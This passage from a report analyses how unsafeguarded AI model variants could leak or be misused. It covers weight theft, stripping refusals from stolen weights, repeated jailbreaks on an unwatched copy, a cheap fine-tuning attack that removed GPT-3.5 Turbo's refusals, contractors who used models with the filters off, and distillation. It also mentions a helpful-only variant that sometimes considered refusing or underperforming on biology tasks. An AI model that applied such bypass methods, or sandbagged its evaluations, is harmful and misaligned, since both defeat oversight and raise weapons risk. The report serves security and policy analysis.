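| Staff or testers can query a variant | The ordinary service, or the original with fewer filters | Possibly the whole difference between a refusal and an answer | Skills beyond the original's, while the access lasts |
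| A customer fine-tunes a model through the developer's service | The ordinary service | Answers that the developer's filters miss | Whatever the customer's own data can teach |

### Theft by a skilled state group

The standard classification of people who might steal a model comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues at the research institute RAND and a security company. It has five levels of attacker: amateurs; professional criminals looking for easy targets; crime syndicates and insiders; ordinary operations by leading state agencies; and those agencies' top-priority operations. The report also recommends five levels of security. According to a summary, also titled *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report, it identifies 38 distinct attack methods and estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

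Anthropic says in its June system card that a highly sophisticated state group that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of gaining access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the weights. It does not think such groups are currently prioritising this, or that the risk is higher than for other models on the market. The comparison with other models is only mildly reassuring, since other companies' weights may be just as easy to steal.

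The same document says that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". Anthropic's launch announcement explains uplift as help with serious harm that people could not have got from other sources, so the claim is about marginal risk as well as ability. Anthropic nevertheless judged that Mythos 5 falls short of its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, because the model cannot replace most kinds of world-class expert. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) points out that Anthropic had rewritten this threshold. It used to cover AI that could "significantly help" such threat actors, so Mythos 5 might well have crossed it under the old wording.

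Much of the evidence for the uplift claim comes from a variant, an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 used by Anthropic's experts and trial participants. Anthropic expected it to be about as capable as the final Mythos 5 but did not compare them directly. It also sometimes considered refusing or underperforming on harmful biology tasks, although Anthropic thinks this did not affect its conclusions.

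One exercise used the final model, with its trained refusals intact. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. Two of the three teams with a general biologist did better than all three teams with a plant-disease specialist, but this is weak evidence, because a random ranking would favor the generalists at least this much one time in five. The exercise shows that the original model can help with advanced biology when a task is harmless or looks harmless. A state laboratory could make many of its tasks look harmless, so refusals might not obstruct it much even before it stripped them.

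A group able to steal a secret model from a leading developer would not take long to strip its refusals. The work might take longer than the ten hours an expert needed for Kimi K2.5, because nobody has adapted public stripping software to the secret model's design, but the group could probably find people to do it. A ready-made refusal-stripped copy would save them only that work.

A domain-trained copy would save the thieves more, because they would not have to assemble expert data, work out which skills the original lacked or pay for failed training runs. How much they would save depends on what they already have. A state with its own weapons laboratories may have better data than the developer, in which case the copy would save it time but give it nothing it could not have made itself.

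Attackers might also learn how to make the variant without stealing it. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later report that uses the same five levels of attacker, identifies 44 ways to steal the know-how behind AI models. This knowledge is spread across code, documents and people's memories, and some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen. A group that has the original weights and knows how the developer trained the variant saves less work by also stealing the variant.

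The later report suggests that most leading developers might already use measures like those in its lower security levels. Those levels are meant for weaker attackers, so even if this is right, it would be little evidence of protection against states. In August 2026, while still working out how dangerous Astra was, OpenAI said it was adding stronger encryption and other protections for the model's weights, isolated test environments, and tighter limits on network access.

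### Theft by a group without machine-learning skill

RAND's levels rank attackers by their ability to break in, which is a different skill from retraining a model. A crime syndicate might bribe an employee for a copy of the weights but have no one who could fine-tune them. The syndicate would avoid the developer's filters but still face the model's refusals, so a refusal-stripped copy would help it more than it would help a state.

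It could still try jailbreaks, and with a stolen copy it could try as many as it liked, because nobody would be watching. Suppose each jailbreak has an 8.5% chance of working, the share of requests that Astra did not refuse in OpenAI's test. If the attempts were independent, eight different jailbreaks would give a 51% chance of at least one success. Real jailbreaks tend to fail for similar reasons, so the true chance would probably be lower. On the developer's own service, a user who made eight such attempts might lose their account.

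There may not be many groups like this. A leading closed model probably needs many specialised chips, and people who can get an undocumented model running on them can probably also find someone to remove its refusals. A less skilled syndicate would be more likely to sell the file or put it online. If it published the original, skilled strangers would strip it, as they do with new open-weight models. The weights would no longer be secret, and a stolen stripped copy would soon be one of many.

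A domain-trained copy would keep its value for longer, because neither the syndicate nor those strangers could easily repeat the training.

### Staff and testers who can query a variant

Most people who work with unreleased models or variants never have the weights. They send questions to a model on the developer's computers, so they cannot turn it into a variant themselves. A fine-tuning expert working as a tester depends on the developer's variant as much as a novice does. If the original refuses everything such a person wants to ask, all the help they get from the developer's models comes from the variant.

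Anthropic discovered in 2026 that it had given far more people unfiltered access than it realised. The Next Web, which read the company's August risk report, says that from May 2025 to April 2026 the filters against biological weapons did not run on Anthropic's platforms for collecting human feedback. About 50,000 contractors had access and produced around 133 million exchanges. Outside companies had vetted them, many without checks that could stop even a fairly unskilled attacker. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of flagged conversations.

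Anthropic later had one of its models search every message the contractors had sent. It flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from exercises that deliberately tested the models with harmful requests. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. They also read 30 of the 378 test conversations, chosen at random, but didn't read the other 348 in this review. That is concerning because The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have been hired for this kind of testing. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the episode raised the real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

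The contractors were using models with the filters off, and the article does not suggest that Anthropic had also removed the trained refusals. In the invented example, turning off the filters raised the share of harmful requests answered from 0.1% to 10%. Giving the contractors a refusal-stripped variant on the same platform would have raised it to 100%.

A few contractors also obtained a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, they could use Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, without its biological filters. Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip and cut off access within 90 minutes. That ended the contractors' use of the model because they had not taken the weights, whereas a thief with a copy of the weights could have kept using it indefinitely.

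Query access can also have lasting effects through distillation, in which someone collects a model's answers and uses them to train a different model. The classifiers around Fable 5 look for distillation attempts, among other things. A person with two weeks' access to an unguarded variant might collect material to train a weaker model of their own, though gathering enough of it unnoticed could be difficult if the developer was monitoring the account.

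Independent testing requires developers to share variants with outsiders. Anthropic gives outside evaluators versions of its models with safety training, versions without it, or both. In a post about its recent security incidents, Anthropic says it has set requirements for partners who run unreleased models without safeguards against hacking, which they must meet before they start.

OpenAI has limited who can use Astra's full hacking abilities. Astra is the first model it has rated "Critical" for hacking. This rating means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a human guiding each step. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the general release on 3 September. According to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), only a small group of testers would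 get the most advanced hacking features. OpenAI planned to extend access later through Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders.

*Path to Astra* describes this as a difference in access and does not mention a separate set of weights, so the testers may be using the original with fewer restrictions. Either way, a criminal who took over a tester's account could get the same help without stealing weights, until OpenAI noticed. In one test with Daybreak Blue access, Astra had to attack 20 recently disclosed flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and it found and used two flaws that nobody had known about.

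### Fine-tuning through the developer's service

Customers of a fine-tuning service send examples to the developer, who trains a private copy that the customers can query but not download. This is the only one of the four routes that lets an outsider convert the model without stealing anything.

Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024) describes an early test of such a service. Researchers from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM weakened the refusals of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo for less than $0.20. The variant answered many kinds of harmful request that were absent from its training, so the researchers concluded that they had removed the safeguards broadly rather than taught the model particular bad behaviours. Checking customers' examples for harmful content would not have been enough to prevent this, because examples that seemed harmless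 could have a similar effect. The researchers argued that fine-tuning services bring the risks of closed models closer to those of open ones.

A gap remains because the variant stays on the developer's computers, where the developer can still filter, monitor and delete it. Such protections may be why fine-tuning through OpenAI's service did not weaken GPT-4o-mini's refusals. In the invented example, a customer who strips a model's refusals but cannot escape its filters raises the share of harmful requests answered from 0.1% to 1%.

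OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages, according to *Deprecations*, its list of services due to end. Organisations that had never used the platform could no longer start using it from 7 May 2026. On 2 July, OpenAI stopped accepting new training jobs from organisations that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027, and can keep using their existing variants until OpenAI retires the underlying models. OpenAI does not cite safety as a reason in the notice.

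The service had already fallen behind OpenAI's best models. *Deprecation of fine tuned models, but still can't access newer ones?* (2026), a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, includes an April answer saying that the company's public documentation listed no GPT-5-family model as available for fine-tuning. A customer in another thread, *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, found only versions of GPT-4.1 and o4-mini available, and OpenAI plans to retire o4-mini on 23 October 2026. A hacker would almost certainly get more from the refusal-stripped copies of GLM-5.3 that anyone can download than from a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

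The Stanford brief listed Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon as also providing or planning such services in 2024. The risk from any of these services depends mainly on how capable its models are and whether the filters still apply to the customer's variant.

### Should a developer make the variant at all?

Anthropic's helpful-only versions and OpenAI's biology variant helped their developers find out how dangerous a model was. Each of them is also one more file to steal. For a particular recipient, the added hazard of making the variant is:

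chance that the variant leaks × (harm possible with the variant − harm possible with whatever else leaked)

If nothing else leaked, the second figure is the harm the recipient could do with public models and other existing resources.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that over a year there is a 2% chance that thieves take both the original and the variant, and a 1% chance that the variant leaks alone. The harm figures in the table are in arbitrary units.

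| Recipient and variant | Harm with variant | Harm with original | Harm with neither | Added hazard, both leak | Added hazard, variant leaks alone | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled group, refusal-stripped | 100 | 98 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| Unskilled group, refusal-stripped | 40 | 20 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| Skilled group, domain-trained | 150 | 98 | 10 | 1.04 | 1.40 | 2.44 |
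| Unskilled group, domain-trained | 50 | 20 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.00 |

When both files leak, the refusal-stripped variant adds ten times as much for the unskilled group as for the skilled one, because the skilled group could have made it from the original. When only the variant leaks, it also serves as a substitute for the original, and the skilled group gains most. Leaks of the variant alone account for about 96% of the first row's total. A developer worried about states should therefore focus on making sure the variant is never easier to steal than the original.

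Sharing copies of the refusal-stripped variant makes a leak more likely. If ten outside laboratories each hold a copy, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of losing it, the chance that at least one does is about 4.9%. For the skilled group, those copies alone would add 4.4 units, far more than the 0.94 in the table. Letting the laboratories query a copy on the developer's computers avoids most of this added risk, but it carries the risks that Anthropic ran into with its contractors.

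The table may overstate the hazard when a variant leaks alone. Thieves who took the variant might have taken the original if the variant had not existed. If they would have done so half the time, the skilled group's average gain from a lone refusal-stripped variant falls from 90 units to 46, and the added hazard from 0.90 to 0.46.

The variant may also prevent some harm. Suppose tests on it alarm the developer into improving security, which lowers the chance of losing the original from 2% to 1.5%. For the skilled group, the stolen original is worth 88 units more than having neither file, so the improvement prevents 0.44 units of expected harm. If the chance of the variant leaking alone stays at 1%, making it adds 0.93 units, which is more than the improvement prevents, so the developer has made things worse. If that chance is only 0.1%, the variant adds 0.12 units and making it was worthwhile.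 The break-even point is a little under 0.5%.

The developer can easily get below that point by deleting the variant after the tests. If the 1% risk is spread evenly over the year, a variant that exists for only a month has less than a 0.1% chance of leaking without the original. The developer can also avoid making a variant for tests that the original does not refuse, as Anthropic did in the crop-disease exercise.

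Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and developers have reason to distrust their own low estimates. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not cover the human feedback platforms as a source of risk, although their filters had been off for months. After finding the gap, the company said there was "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".
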